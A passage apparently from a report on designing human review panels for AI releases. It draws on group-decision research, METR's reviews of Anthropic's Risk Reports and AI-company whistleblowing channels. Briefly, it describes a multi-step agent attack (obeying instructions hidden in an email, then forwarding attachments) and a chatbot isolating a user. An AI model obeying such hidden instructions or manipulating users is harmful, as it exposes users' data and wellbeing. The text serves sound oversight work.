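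Sharing information also seems to matter when there is no hidden profile. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that groups that shared more performed better whether or not the task contained a hidden profile, although only eight of the studies they classified by type of task lacked one. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, also argue that the lessons apply to group decisions in general. In their model, a group does better than its members could alone when it discusses and processes information intensively and with little bias, and neither condition is specific to hidden profiles.

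AI review may also be especially prone to hidden profiles because developers usually fix the obvious flaws first. What everyone on the board reads will therefore tend to be reassuring, and a larger share of the remaining flaws will be ones that no single test or team could detect. This is an inference from how development works, and no one has measured it.

Real boards also differ from the laboratory groups in other ways that could help or hurt them. Boards have more than five minutes, can consult documents and can ask for further tests, so they should do better than groups of students working from memory. But the researchers told the people choosing a professor that one applicant was clearly the best on the full information, whereas a board gets no hint that there is anything left to find.

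Hidden profiles arise in red teams when an attack needs several steps. One member may find that an agent obeys instructions concealed in an email, and another that it can forward attachments without asking. Either might dismiss her own finding as minor if she doesn't hear about the other. Hidden profiles are less common in labelling groups, because each rater usually sees the whole answer. They can still arise when a pattern is spread over many conversations, such as a chatbot gradually isolating a user from his friends, and different raters read conversations from different days.

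### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's Risk Reports provide an example of unshared evidence changing a reviewer's assessment. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this claim for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They reviewed only the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one.

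Those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions.

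As in the experiments, the widely shared evidence was more reassuring than the rest. But this was not a complete hidden profile, because one team had all the decisive examples and its overall answer stayed the same.

More evidence can also reassure a reviewer. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A panel that pools only worrying facts will raise needless alarms.

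METR later got much more access. Anthropic gave it a private version of its August Risk Report and extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks were low, but thought the company's models might already have crossed its early warning threshold in July.

Outsiders could not check all of the reasoning behind METR's work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). It said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

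The table shows outsiders that relevant facts exist and who has them, much as a group's members benefit from being told who knows what. It can't help an outside specialist whose knowledge would change the meaning of a redacted fact, because she never sees the fact and METR may not realise that it should ask her. To combine such facts, a company or regulator would have to give several reviewers with different expertise the same confidential access and let them compare their findings.

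## Elicitation order: who judges what, and when

A company that gives several reviewers the same confidential access still has to decide when they should compare notes. They may copy each other if they talk too early, but if they never talk, nobody will connect Dora's temporary folder with Fay's contractors.

Elicitation order is the sequence in which members give judgments, see evidence and learn each other's views. It involves four choices: whether members judge privately before they discuss, who speaks first, whether members see each other's evidence before they give a verdict, and whether they judge again after the discussion. A panel can get one of these right and another wrong. For example, if members write down verdicts before a meeting but then settle on a joint answer aloud, their first judgments are protected from each other's influence, but their final judgment is not.

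### Delphi, nominal groups and IDEA

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to collect forecasts from experts who never meet. A facilitator sends every expert the same questions, and each answers alone. The facilitator sends back an anonymous summary, usually the median answer and the range of the middle half of the answers, often with the reasons experts gave for unusual answers. The experts then revise their answers privately. The cycle repeats for a set number of rounds or until the answers stop changing, and the median of the last round is the result.

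In the nominal group technique, which André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven introduced around 1970, people meet in one room but delay discussion. Members first write down their ideas in silence. They then take turns reading out one item each, and a facilitator lists the items without debate until nobody has anything to add. Next, the group goes through the list to clarify each item. Finally, members rank or rate the items privately, and the facilitator adds up the results.

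This technique suits panels whose members know different things. In a free conversation, Dora, Emil and Fay would probably not mention all three crucial facts. If they go round the table until their lists are empty, they will mention every fact they wrote down.

In the IDEA protocol, which researchers at the University of Melbourne developed in the 2010s, experts make private estimates before and after a discussion. The name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert investigates the question and gives a first estimate, typically a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. The experts then see each other's estimates and discuss them with a facilitator, who checks that they understand the question in the same way and asks for reasons and counter-evidence. They don't have to agree, and each then makes a second private estimate. A coordinator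 combines these second estimates, usually by averaging.

Delphi facilitators commonly stop when the answers converge, which is risky because people can converge without becoming more accurate.

### Does discussion make estimates better?

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students worked in groups of 12, answered each question five times and earned money for accurate answers. Between rounds they saw the group's average, everyone's answers or nothing, depending on the question. When students saw other people's answers, their estimates converged and they became more confident, but their combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate.

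An identity helps to explain what changed. If $x_i$ is one member's estimate, $\bar{x}$ the average of all $n$ estimates and $\theta$ the truth, then

$$(\bar{x}-\theta)^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\theta)^2-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

The group's error equals the average individual error minus the diversity of the estimates. Suppose three reviewers estimate how many hours a novice would need to get past a filter, and the right answer is nine. They first say 2, 6 and 16, then hear each other and say 7, 8 and 9. The average is eight both times, so the panel is no more accurate, although each member is much closer to the truth. But a manager who sees only the later answers would think nine hours was the upper limit. Lorenz and colleagues also found that after students saw each other's answers, the truth lay nearer the edge of the group's range.

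Becker (2018) argued in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect a modest improvement. In a larger experiment, published in 2017 with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola, he put people in online networks of 40. Each person made an estimate, saw the average estimate of their contacts, and revised their own twice. In decentralized networks, where everyone had equally many contacts, the error of the group's average fell by 10%. It did not fall significantly in control groups that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. People who started closer to the truth changed their answers less, so the others' answers moved towards theirs.

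In centralized networks, one randomly chosen member had far more contacts than the rest, and the group's estimates moved toward that person's. The error of the group's average estimate fell by 43% when the central member's estimate pulled the average toward the truth and rose by 19% when it pulled the average away.

A later experiment did not reproduce the gain from exchanging numerical estimates. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, put 4,000 people into groups of 20. Half the groups saw each other's estimates over several rounds, much as in Delphi, and half talked in a chat room for three minutes. The average estimate became more accurate in 45% of the groups that exchanged estimates and 54% of those that talked, and neither figure is clearly different from the 50% expected by chance.

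When most members' initial estimates were on the same side of the group's average as the truth, discussion improved the average 69% of the time, compared with only 40% when most were on the other side. Becker and colleagues think this is because a conversation gives a few people most of the influence, as in a centralized network.

Suppose five reviewers estimate what share of attacks will get past a filter, and they say 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 22%. The average is 6%. If the true share is 3%, four of the five are on the same side of the average as the truth, and discussion will probably help. If the true share is 10%, only the reviewer who said 22% is on the same side as the truth, and whoever dominates the discussion will probably pull the average the wrong way. In this second case only one member has noticed the problem, which is unfortunately when a panel is most useful.

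The high estimate could also be a wild guess. People's numerical estimates are often skewed, with most low and a few extremely high. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that unequal influence tends to help when estimates are skewed this way. A randomly chosen leader is unlikely to be the person with the wild guess, so the group moves away from it. No one can tell from the five numbers in the filter example whether 22% is a wild guess or the only informed answer, so someone has to ask that reviewer what she saw.

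### Several small groups

Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) found a much more favourable result for discussion in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*. They asked 5,180 people at a live event questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then spent a minute agreeing on an answer in groups of five, then answered alone again. The average of four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's initial answers.

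The benefit came from combining groups. A single group's answer was no better than the average of its five members' initial answers, and the average of two groups' answers was no better than the average of their ten members' initial answers. A company with one review board therefore can't count on this benefit.

After discussion, answers became more similar within each group and more different between groups, so combining answers from one member of each of several groups worked especially well. Five revised answers from five different groups, when combined, were more accurate on average than all 5,180 initial answers combined. Answering twice without discussion reduced the error by less than 3%, so the discussion must have helped.

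Sharing reasons may explain why these groups did better than the ones in Zurich, where Lorenz's students saw only numbers. When Navajas and colleagues repeated their experiment with 100 people in a laboratory, participants said that sharing arguments had contributed most to their group's answer. The groups were also more accurate than any of seven simple rules for combining the initial answers, such as following the most confident member. But the chat groups of 20 could share arguments too, and their results were mixed. Perhaps 20 people can't reason together in three minutes as well as five can in one, though neither experiment tested this.

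The conflicting results are therefore compatible. Discussion is most likely to help when members exchange reasons, when nobody dominates or the dominant person happens to be right, and when someone combines the answers of several separate groups. Most of this evidence comes from strangers answering trivia questions, who had little evidence to show each other. A reviewer with a log excerpt can prove her point, so a lone doubter on a board should persuade the others more easily than a lone correct guesser in a trivia group. Discussion can also improve judgments that aren't numerical. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports gains from debate among people who had to choose between two competing statements.

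### Panels that agree only with themselves

Expert panels show the same pattern of agreement within groups and disagreement between them. For *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) recruited 42 experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and divided them into four panels, which scored applications from the same pool. Discussion moved the panels' scores further apart, although the researchers had expected it to bring them closer together.

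*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Before the discussion, agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. Afterwards, it was 0.67 among members of the same panel but −0.05 between panels. The last figure is imprecise because few applications came before all four panels.

Part of the reason is that panels settled on different meanings for the scores as reviewers challenged colleagues whose numbers didn't seem to match their comments. A company with several boards could reduce this problem by defining its scale beforehand, for instance by saying that a score of four means a novice could get past the filters within a week.

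Hofer and colleagues found something similar in hospitals in 2000. Thirteen physicians reviewed the records of 95 patients and judged whether medical care had caused a serious adverse event. They then discussed the cases in pairs and judged them again. Agreement within pairs rose from 0.46 to 0.71, but agreement between physicians from different pairs rose only from 0.36 to 0.40.

In Finland, Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that assessed the same 65 grant applications. Discussion did not make the reviewers' assessments more reliable. Pier and colleagues class a 2007 study of grant committees by Obrecht and colleagues among those that covered a single panel or an isolated set of panels, which makes it weaker evidence on whether separate panels agree.

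None of these studies had a correct answer to compare the scores with. Navajas's groups also moved apart, yet their combined answers became more accurate, so disagreement between panels doesn't prove that talking made them worse. It does mean that agreement within one board is poor evidence that another board would have reached the same decision. Asking members whether the meeting was useful doesn't help much either. Grant reviewers surveyed by Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues (2020) in *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* viewed panel discussions favourably, but Lorenz's students grew more confident without becoming more accurate as a group.

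More independent reviews would make scores more reliable, but a company may need many. *Why do reviewers disagree?*, an analysis of 134,000 grant reviews at four funders, estimates that funders would need 8 to 15 reviewers per application to reach a conventional standard of good reliability.

Discussion sometimes preserves reviewers' doubts. *Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)* describes a process in which three reviewers rated each study separately and then agreed on a rating. In 21 of 27 cases they adopted the lowest, and so harshest, individual rating, and in the other six they chose one level above it. The researchers concluded that discussion finds problems better than independent review alone. But taking the lowest of the three ratings would have produced the same result in those 21 cases without a meeting.

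### Who speaks first

A chair who holds a discussion must choose who opens it. The largest test of whether that choice matters took place at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). For *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) selected 1,544 of the conference's 4,625 submissions, choosing papers that seemed borderline and on which the reviewers' initial scores differed.

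For a random half of the papers, the researchers asked the most positive reviewer to open the online discussion, and for the rest they asked the most negative one. After giving the opener a two-day head start, they asked the reviewer at the other extreme to contribute, so that both halves would have similar participants. They didn't tell reviewers about the experiment. If people tended to follow the first speaker, papers with a positive opener should have done better.

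| | Most positive reviewer asked to open | Most negative reviewer asked to open |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 755 | 789 |
| Chosen reviewer did open the discussion | 53% | 59% |
| Average initial score of reviewers who opened (1 to 6) | 4.03 | 2.76 |
| Change in the average score from all reviewers | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Papers accepted | 21% | 25% |

Acceptance was lower with a positive opener, the opposite of what herding would produce, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.122). The 95% confidence interval runs from 8 percentage points fewer acceptances to 1 point more. The requests changed who opened the discussion for about 44% of papers. Even after adjusting for that, the results are consistent with a positive opener raising acceptance by at most about two points.

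The most likely explanation is that reviewers had already submitted written reviews and could read each other's. The opinion of the reviewer who opened the discussion was therefore no surprise, and the others had already committed to their own. The reviews also gave both scores and reasons, which makes a cascade less likely. The task may have mattered too, since reviewing a paper requires more analysis than the problems in most laboratory studies.

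The trial can't confirm this explanation because every paper had written reviews. Testing it would require a second set of discussions without them. The trial also doesn't show whether the decisions were right, or what happens when a senior manager opens a meeting in person. The conference abstract *Effect of Positive vs Negative Reviewer-Led Discussion on Herding and Acceptance Rates* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues) concluded that "no specific measures to counteract herding are needed". That is reasonable for ICML, but written reviews may themselves be such a measure, so a board that meets without them shouldn't rely on this result.

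Older studies suggest that people who choose to speak first have more influence than people picked to do so. In 1987, McGuire and colleagues found that the first solution proposed predicted a group's decision better than the average of its members' earlier private opinions. But an assertive person may both speak first and argue harder afterwards. When Weisband chose the first speaker at random in 1992, that person had much less influence than a volunteer, although everyone knew the choice was random.

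How much someone says may matter more than when they first speak. In the chat groups of 20, the average estimate was more likely to improve when the most talkative member's initial estimate was on the same side of the average as the correct answer. Talkative members were hardly more accurate than quiet ones, so a chair has little reason to let them dominate.

NIH panels have a stronger form of the first-speaker problem. Usually three reviewers study an application in detail and announce their scores, and *Laughter and the Chair* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2019) notes that these scores anchor everyone else's. The other members record their scores privately, and only those who disagree enough to go outside the announced range are expected to say so.

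### Does an inspection need a meeting?

In a traditional software inspection, several people read a design or a piece of code separately and then meet to collect the faults. Lawrence Votta of AT&T Bell Laboratories found in *Does Every Inspection Need a Meeting?* (1993) that these meetings uncovered only a few percent of the faults, and that arranging them took far more time than managers realised. He suggested collecting faults in writing, by telephone or in conversations between two or three people instead.

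Two years later, Adam Porter, Votta and Victor Basili reported an experiment in which graduate students inspected software requirements. The groups found some new faults in their meetings but failed to record some that members had found beforehand. On average, the gains and losses cancelled out.

Software inspection is closer to AI oversight than guessing the height of a tower is, because both involve looking for faults. Red teams and labelling groups can probably follow Votta's advice and file most findings in writing. A meeting is still useful for checking whether a flag is a false alarm and for connecting facts that seem harmless separately.

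It would be safer for a board to skip its meeting only after every member has read the others' observations and still sees no problem. Meeting only when first verdicts differ would save time, but Dora, Emil and Fay would then miss the meeting they need, since all three would pass the agent.

### Evidence first or verdict first

Writing down a verdict early helps people resist a wrong majority, but it can also make them discount what they learn later. The right order therefore depends on how the evidence is distributed among the panel's members. Raters usually see the whole answer they are labeling, so they can label it before they see labels from colleagues or an AI system. Members of a review board often know different things, so they should exchange written observations before each records a private verdict.

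A red-teamer with a working attack should report it at once, because others may be able to build on it. She can wait to rate its severity until she has seen what else the team has found.

### Judging again after the discussion

Participants in Navajas's study made 31% less error individually when they answered again in private after discussing the questions in their groups. Averaging these second answers was also more accurate overall than averaging the answers the groups agreed on, though this varied by question. A panel should therefore end by collecting a private judgment from each member instead of negotiating a joint one.

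The panel should keep its members' first judgments as well as their revised ones. Suppose five members initially put the chance of a serious flaw at 3%, 5%, 5%, 8% and 40%, and after a meeting at 5%, 6%, 6%, 8% and 12%. The average falls from 12.2% to 7.4%. The later average is better if someone showed the fifth member that the vulnerable server had been shut down, but the earlier one may be better if she just got tired of being alone. A decision-maker who receives only the second set of numbers can't see that her estimate fell, and so won't know to ask why.

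### A timed release review

The following schedule applies these findings to a board of five with four days to review a coding agent. The times are suggestions, and nobody has tested the sequence as a whole.

| Time | What the board does |
|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | The coordinator sends everyone the test report, the exact question and the definition of a serious flaw. Each member also gets a different set of raw logs to examine. |
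| Tuesday, 17:00 | Each member has submitted a list of observations, including ones that seem harmless, but no verdict. |
| Wednesday, 9:00 | The coordinator releases all five lists at once. |
| Wednesday, 15:00 | Each member has privately submitted a probability of a serious flaw and the main reason for it. |
| Thursday, 10:00 | The members meet and take turns raising one observation each until they run out. The chair goes last. |
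| Thursday, 10:20 | They assume that a stranger has obtained a customer's files and try to work out how. They discuss evidence and possible tests, but not their probabilities. |
| Thursday, 11:10 | Each member privately submits a second probability and explains any change. |
| Thursday, 11:20 | The coordinator shows both sets of probabilities. Members discuss large changes and any doubt that remains, but nobody has to revise a number again. |
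| Thursday, 12:00 | The coordinator sends the decision-maker both sets, the reasons and a list of unanswered questions. |

The meeting lasts no more than two hours. If the board has only one afternoon, it can shorten the reading and the discussion, but members should still submit their observations and first probabilities before anyone speaks. If someone discovers an important new fact on Thursday, the board should postpone the second judgment until everyone has had time to examine that fact.

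## Anonymity: who is hidden from whom

The coordinator of a release review also has to decide which contributions carry names and who sees those names. Dora's note about the temporary folder could circulate with her name, and her estimate of the chance of a serious flaw without it. The decision-maker could see names that the other members don't, or the reverse.

"Anonymous" can therefore mean four different things, depending on who can't see the names.

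| Names hidden from | What a member might otherwise fear |
|---|---|
| Other members | Ridicule, or having to contradict a senior colleague |
| The chair or decision-maker | Losing a promotion or a seat on the panel |
| The developer under review | Losing access, contracts or a future job there |
| The public | Attacks from outside, or an awkward remark that people quote years later |

The decision-maker and the developer are the same organisation on a company's own board, but separate on a regulator's panel. A member of the regulator's panel may be happy to let the regulator know her name but want it hidden from the company.

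Anonymity also differs from confidentiality, in which somebody knows the name and promises not to share it. Delphi panels are usually confidential in this sense, because the facilitator knows who sent each answer. A stable pseudonym, such as "Reviewer 3", hides the name but links everything that one person writes. Others can then ask Reviewer 3 a question, or notice that her last four flags were right. But if her name leaks once, everything she has written under that label can be traced to her.

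### Does hiding names bring out doubts?

The argument for anonymity has three premises:

1. People withhold doubts because they expect to pay for voicing them.
2. They pay only if others know who spoke.
3. Removing the names keeps others from knowing.

Fear is only one reason for silence. Some of Asch's subjects believed the majority was right, and a board member who leaves it to the biologist to raise an objection may not be afraid of anything. Anonymity might even make her less likely to speak, because nobody can ask her later why she didn't.

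Anonymity also doesn't remove every pressure on panel members. An employee who owns shares in the company may lose money if she delays a launch, even if no one knows she did it. Deutsch and Gerard's subjects followed the group's wrong answer nearly as often when they were anonymous as when they sat face to face.

The third premise is the most doubtful for a small panel. In *Attribution accuracy when using anonymity in group support systems*, Hayne and Rice (1997) studied how well members of seven long-standing groups could tell who had written which comments when meeting software removed the names. In research of this kind, people guess better than chance, but most of their guesses are wrong. Comments with an evaluative tone, especially humorous ones, are easier to attribute.

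On a panel of five, a member who reads an unsigned comment has four possible authors to choose from, so a blind guess is right 25% of the time. The subject of the comment can make the author much easier to guess. If it concerns growing a pathogen, and the panel's only biologist is ten times as likely to have written it as each of the other three, the chance that it's hers is 10/13, or 77%. Doubts that only one member is qualified to have are therefore the easiest to trace, and they are also the most important for the panel to hear. Wrong guesses do harm too, because a colleague who said nothing may be blamed for the comment.

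Experiments with meeting software suggest that anonymity brings out criticism. Jessup, Connolly and Galegher found in *The effects of anonymity on GDSS group process with an idea-generating task* that anonymous members wrote more comments than named ones, and more critical and probing ones. In *Effects of Anonymity and Evaluative Tone on Idea Generation in Computer-Mediated Groups*, the researchers planted one member in each group to type either supportive or critical remarks. Anonymous groups with a critical planted member produced the most comments and the most original solutions, but the average quality of the solutions was the same in every condition. Across 12 studies of such software, the only reliable effect of anonymity was to increase contributions, especially critical ones. The studies did not support the idea that anonymity improves decisions.

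More criticism can help a panel find flaws even if the average quality stays the same. If one comment in five identifies a real flaw, going from ten comments to 15 raises the number of real flaws found from two to three and the number of false leads to check from eight to 12.

### The UAI 2022 trial

The best evidence on experts comes from the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), where Rastogi and colleagues randomly divided the papers and their reviewers into two halves. Each paper typically had three or four reviewers, who submitted independent reviews and then discussed the paper in writing on a forum. Reviewers could see each other's names in only one of the halves. In both halves, reviewers' names were hidden from authors but visible to the meta-reviewer, who made the final decision on the paper.

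| | Anonymous | Named |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 322 | 310 |
| Posts per reviewer on each paper | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Posts per junior reviewer on each paper | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Posts per senior reviewer on each paper | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Decision closest to a senior reviewer's first score | 40% | 50% |
| Decision closest to a junior reviewer's first score | 29% | 25% |
| Politeness of posts (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.71 |
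| Felt comfortable expressing an opinion (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.10 |
| Papers accepted | 36% | 37% |

Anonymous reviewers wrote about 14% more posts, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). The share of reviewers who posted anything about a paper hardly differed, at 36% and 34%.

Nearly all the extra posts came from senior reviewers. Junior reviewers, here graduate students and postdocs, posted almost equally often in both halves, although the usual argument for anonymity predicts that they will speak more freely when nobody can see who they are. Rastogi and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. Senior people may have more reputation to lose by being wrong in front of their peers. Or perhaps a professor can settle a point with one remark when their name is visible, but has to argue for it when their name is hidden.

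The second explanation fits the results on influence. In each half, 242 papers had both senior and junior reviewers. When names were visible, the final decision was closest to a senior reviewer's initial score more often, and the gap between senior and junior influence was significantly wider (p = 0.04). The meta-reviewers knew everyone's rank in both halves, so anonymity can't have worked by hiding rank from them. If the effect is real, it probably arose in the discussion.

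Rastogi and colleagues describe senior reviewers' extra influence as "undue". The trial can't establish that, because nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance, and the senior reviewers may have been right more often.

The trial found no sign that anonymity made reviewers rude, which some conference organisers had worried about. Its measure was crude, though. A language model scored the posts, and two scorings of the same posts had a correlation of only 0.42. Reviewers also knew that the meta-reviewer could see who they were, which may have kept them civil.

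In a survey, reviewers and meta-reviewers leaned slightly towards hiding names, with an average of 0.35 on a scale from −2 to 2. They considered reviewers' feeling safe to express opinions most important and politeness least important. Yet reviewers whose names were visible felt no less comfortable than those whose names were hidden. Fewer than a quarter of those asked replied, so people with strong views may be over-represented.

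Twelve of 167 respondents had experienced dishonest behaviour that they linked to visible names, nearly always at other conferences. Some described reviewers' names reaching the authors, who could then pressure the reviewers. Even when names were hidden, respondents recalled a meta-reviewer who revealed a reviewer's identity and well-known researchers who announced their own to sway the discussion. A panel that hides names therefore needs a rule against members revealing their own.

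UAI's reviewers mostly worked for different institutions and had already put their criticisms in writing. Employees on a review board have more to fear from being named, so anonymity could help them more. But anonymity is also harder to provide for them, because they know each other's specialities and turns of phrase.

### What a panel loses without names

Groups solve more hidden profiles when their members know who knows what. If Emil reads an unsigned note that a backup runs every hour, he can't tell whether it comes from an engineer who has seen the schedule or from someone repeating a rumour. Adding the author's job to the note would help, but on a panel of five the job usually identifies the person.

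Anonymity also makes it harder to ask follow-up questions. When GPT-4o seemed "slightly off" to OpenAI's testers, the obvious next step was to ask them what they had seen, but nobody can question the author of an unsigned note left in a box. A pseudonym or a two-way message system solves most of this problem, though each answer gives readers another clue to the author's identity.

Anonymous members may also prepare less carefully, and their conflicts of interest are harder to detect. An unsigned "pass" could come from someone who didn't read the logs or whose bonus depends on the launch.

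The release review could avoid much of this by putting names on observations but not on probabilities. Everyone would know that Emil wrote the note about backups, and could question him about it, without learning whether he wanted to stop the release. The coordinator would know who gave each probability but keep it confidential, and could privately ask a member why her estimate had changed. This won't protect someone whose observation is unwelcome, so members also need a way to submit an occasional unsigned note.

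### When the public can read the discussion

Panel members could become more careful or more timid if their names and words are published. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) found signs of both effects at the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American interest rates.

Staff had recorded the committee's meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the recordings were later erased. In October 1993 most of them learned that the archives contained near-verbatim transcripts. Under political pressure, the Federal Reserve agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members could expect the same for future meetings. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

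Hansen and colleagues compared the four years before the change with the four years after it, using the 19 members who were serving when it happened. In the two main parts of each meeting, members presented their prepared views of the economy and then discussed what to do about interest rates, with Greenspan speaking first in that discussion. After the change, members cited 53% more numbers when discussing the economy. When discussing interest rates, they spoke at greater length but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions.

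The economy and trends in economics were changing at the same time, so the researchers also compared newer members with more experienced ones. Newcomers' careers depend more on what outsiders think of them, so they should react more strongly to publication. Relative to colleagues with 20 more years at the Federal Reserve, newer members began to cite more numbers and raise more varied topics when discussing the economy, which suggests better preparation. In the policy discussion, they kept to fewer topics and became slightly less likely to disagree with Greenspan. The number of questions they asked also fell relative to experienced colleagues, by about half the committee's earlier average.

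To weigh these effects against each other, Hansen and colleagues measured how much the topics a member raised in the first discussion reappeared in what others said in the second. By this measure, newer members gained influence, particularly over Greenspan. The researchers concluded that the gain in preparation was at least as important as the conformity. However, this conclusion is about influence, and the committee's decisions may not have improved. The lost questions may also matter more on an oversight panel, where a single question about a backup server can expose a flaw.

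A later analysis, *Reading the Room with AI* (Ortiz and Rodrigo, 2026), used an index of disagreement based on the wording of the transcripts. The index averaged 0.43 before the change and 0.24 after it, but the disagreement that remained was no less informative about future economic growth. Disagreement had been declining since the early 1980s, so publication probably doesn't account for the whole fall.

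The FOMC also publishes minutes three weeks after each meeting, generally using phrases such as "several participants" instead of names. Ortiz and Rodrigo found that growth forecasts became 4 to 6% more accurate when they included disagreement that appeared in the minutes but not in the vote. Disagreement measured from the verbatim transcripts didn't improve the forecasts. The result suggests that a panel can publish a useful record of its doubts without naming who held them, though forecasting growth is very different from finding flaws in a model.

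### Anthropic's reporting channel

A reporting channel is for people with a concern that they can't or won't raise in the ordinary process. In December 2025 Anthropic published its policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous AI capabilities. AIWI, which campaigns for AI companies to make such policies public, gives the details in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

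An employee who suspects a breach can report it without giving her name on a platform run by NAVEX, an outside company. She can use her own device, and she receives a random password so she can log in later to add information or exchange messages. Reports go to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, then co-founder Jared Kaplan, or to the president if they are about that officer. Anthropic says it considers people who raise such concerns internally to be legally protected from retaliation, though AIWI had not yet established the legal basis for this.

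The policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Someone who thinks the model is dangerous even though Anthropic has followed its rules has no breach to report. Other misconduct fell under separate policies that were not public at the time. It was also unclear how far the protection extended to outside research partners.

The platform can remove a reporter's name but not the details that identify her. If only three people had access to a log, a report that describes it has three possible authors. A ban on retaliation is supposed to protect the reporter if someone works out who she is, but she may struggle to prove that a bad performance review was a punishment. Since the report goes to a senior executive, the company still decides what to do about it.

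AIWI cites American securities cases to show why this matters. In 2021, 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, as had 95% of the people in documented cases of retaliation. The two figures describe different groups, so the true difference in risk is unknown, but if they described the same population, internal reporters would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as the rest. Some difference is inevitable, because an employer can't punish a report it doesn't know about.

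### Staff doubts about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 2026) reports on conversations with more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees who knew about the models also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

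OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to delays in training a recent model to allow for more security.

The report does not show that internal channels failed. Mills describes open debate inside both companies, so many of these doubts had evidently reached colleagues, and perhaps executives who disagreed. People who talk to reporters are not a random sample of employees. Speaking anonymously doesn't prove that someone was afraid to speak at work, since companies commonly forbid staff to discuss unreleased products with the press. Some people express similar worries publicly. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead posted that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", quoting an essay by the company's chief executive, which probably made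 it much easier to say.

Judging the channels would require figures on how people use them. AIWI wants companies to publish the number of reports they receive, the share that are anonymous, how often people who report suffer retaliation, and whether they are satisfied with the process. A high share of anonymous reports could mean that staff don't trust the company with their names, and a low number of reports could mean that little is wrong or that few people trust the channel. When Anthropic published its policy, four of the six large AI companies that AIWI tracks had not fully published theirs.

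## Aggregation rules: how many doubts should count

If four members of a review board approve a release and one objects, the objection may stop the release, lead to another test or change nothing. The result depends on the aggregation rule, which combines the members' judgments into one decision. If a panel never chooses a rule, the chair's judgment in each case usually serves as one.

### Quorums, averages and weights

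The simplest rules set a quorum, the minimum number of members who must flag a case before the panel acts. On a panel of five, acting on any single flag is a quorum of one, and acting on a majority is a quorum of three. "Unanimity" can mean opposite things. If every member must approve a release, one flag blocks it, so the quorum is one. If every member must object before the panel blocks a release, the quorum is five.

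A panel can also average its members' estimates of the probability of a problem and act when the average passes a threshold, or weight the votes so that a reliable member's flag counts for more.

These rules can give different results for the same opinions. In the earlier example of a release review, five members put the chance of a serious flaw at 3%, 5%, 5%, 8% and 40%. Suppose the board wants to hold back any release with at least a 10% chance of a flaw. Only one member would flag this release, so a quorum of one holds it back and a quorum of two lets it through. The average is 12.2%, so an averaging rule also holds it back. The median, which Delphi panels commonly use, is only 5%, so a median rule lets it through. With an odd number of members, the median reaches the threshold exactly when a majority of the members' estimates do, so a company that collects probabilities and then acts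 on the median makes the same decision it would have made by majority vote.

### What each quorum catches

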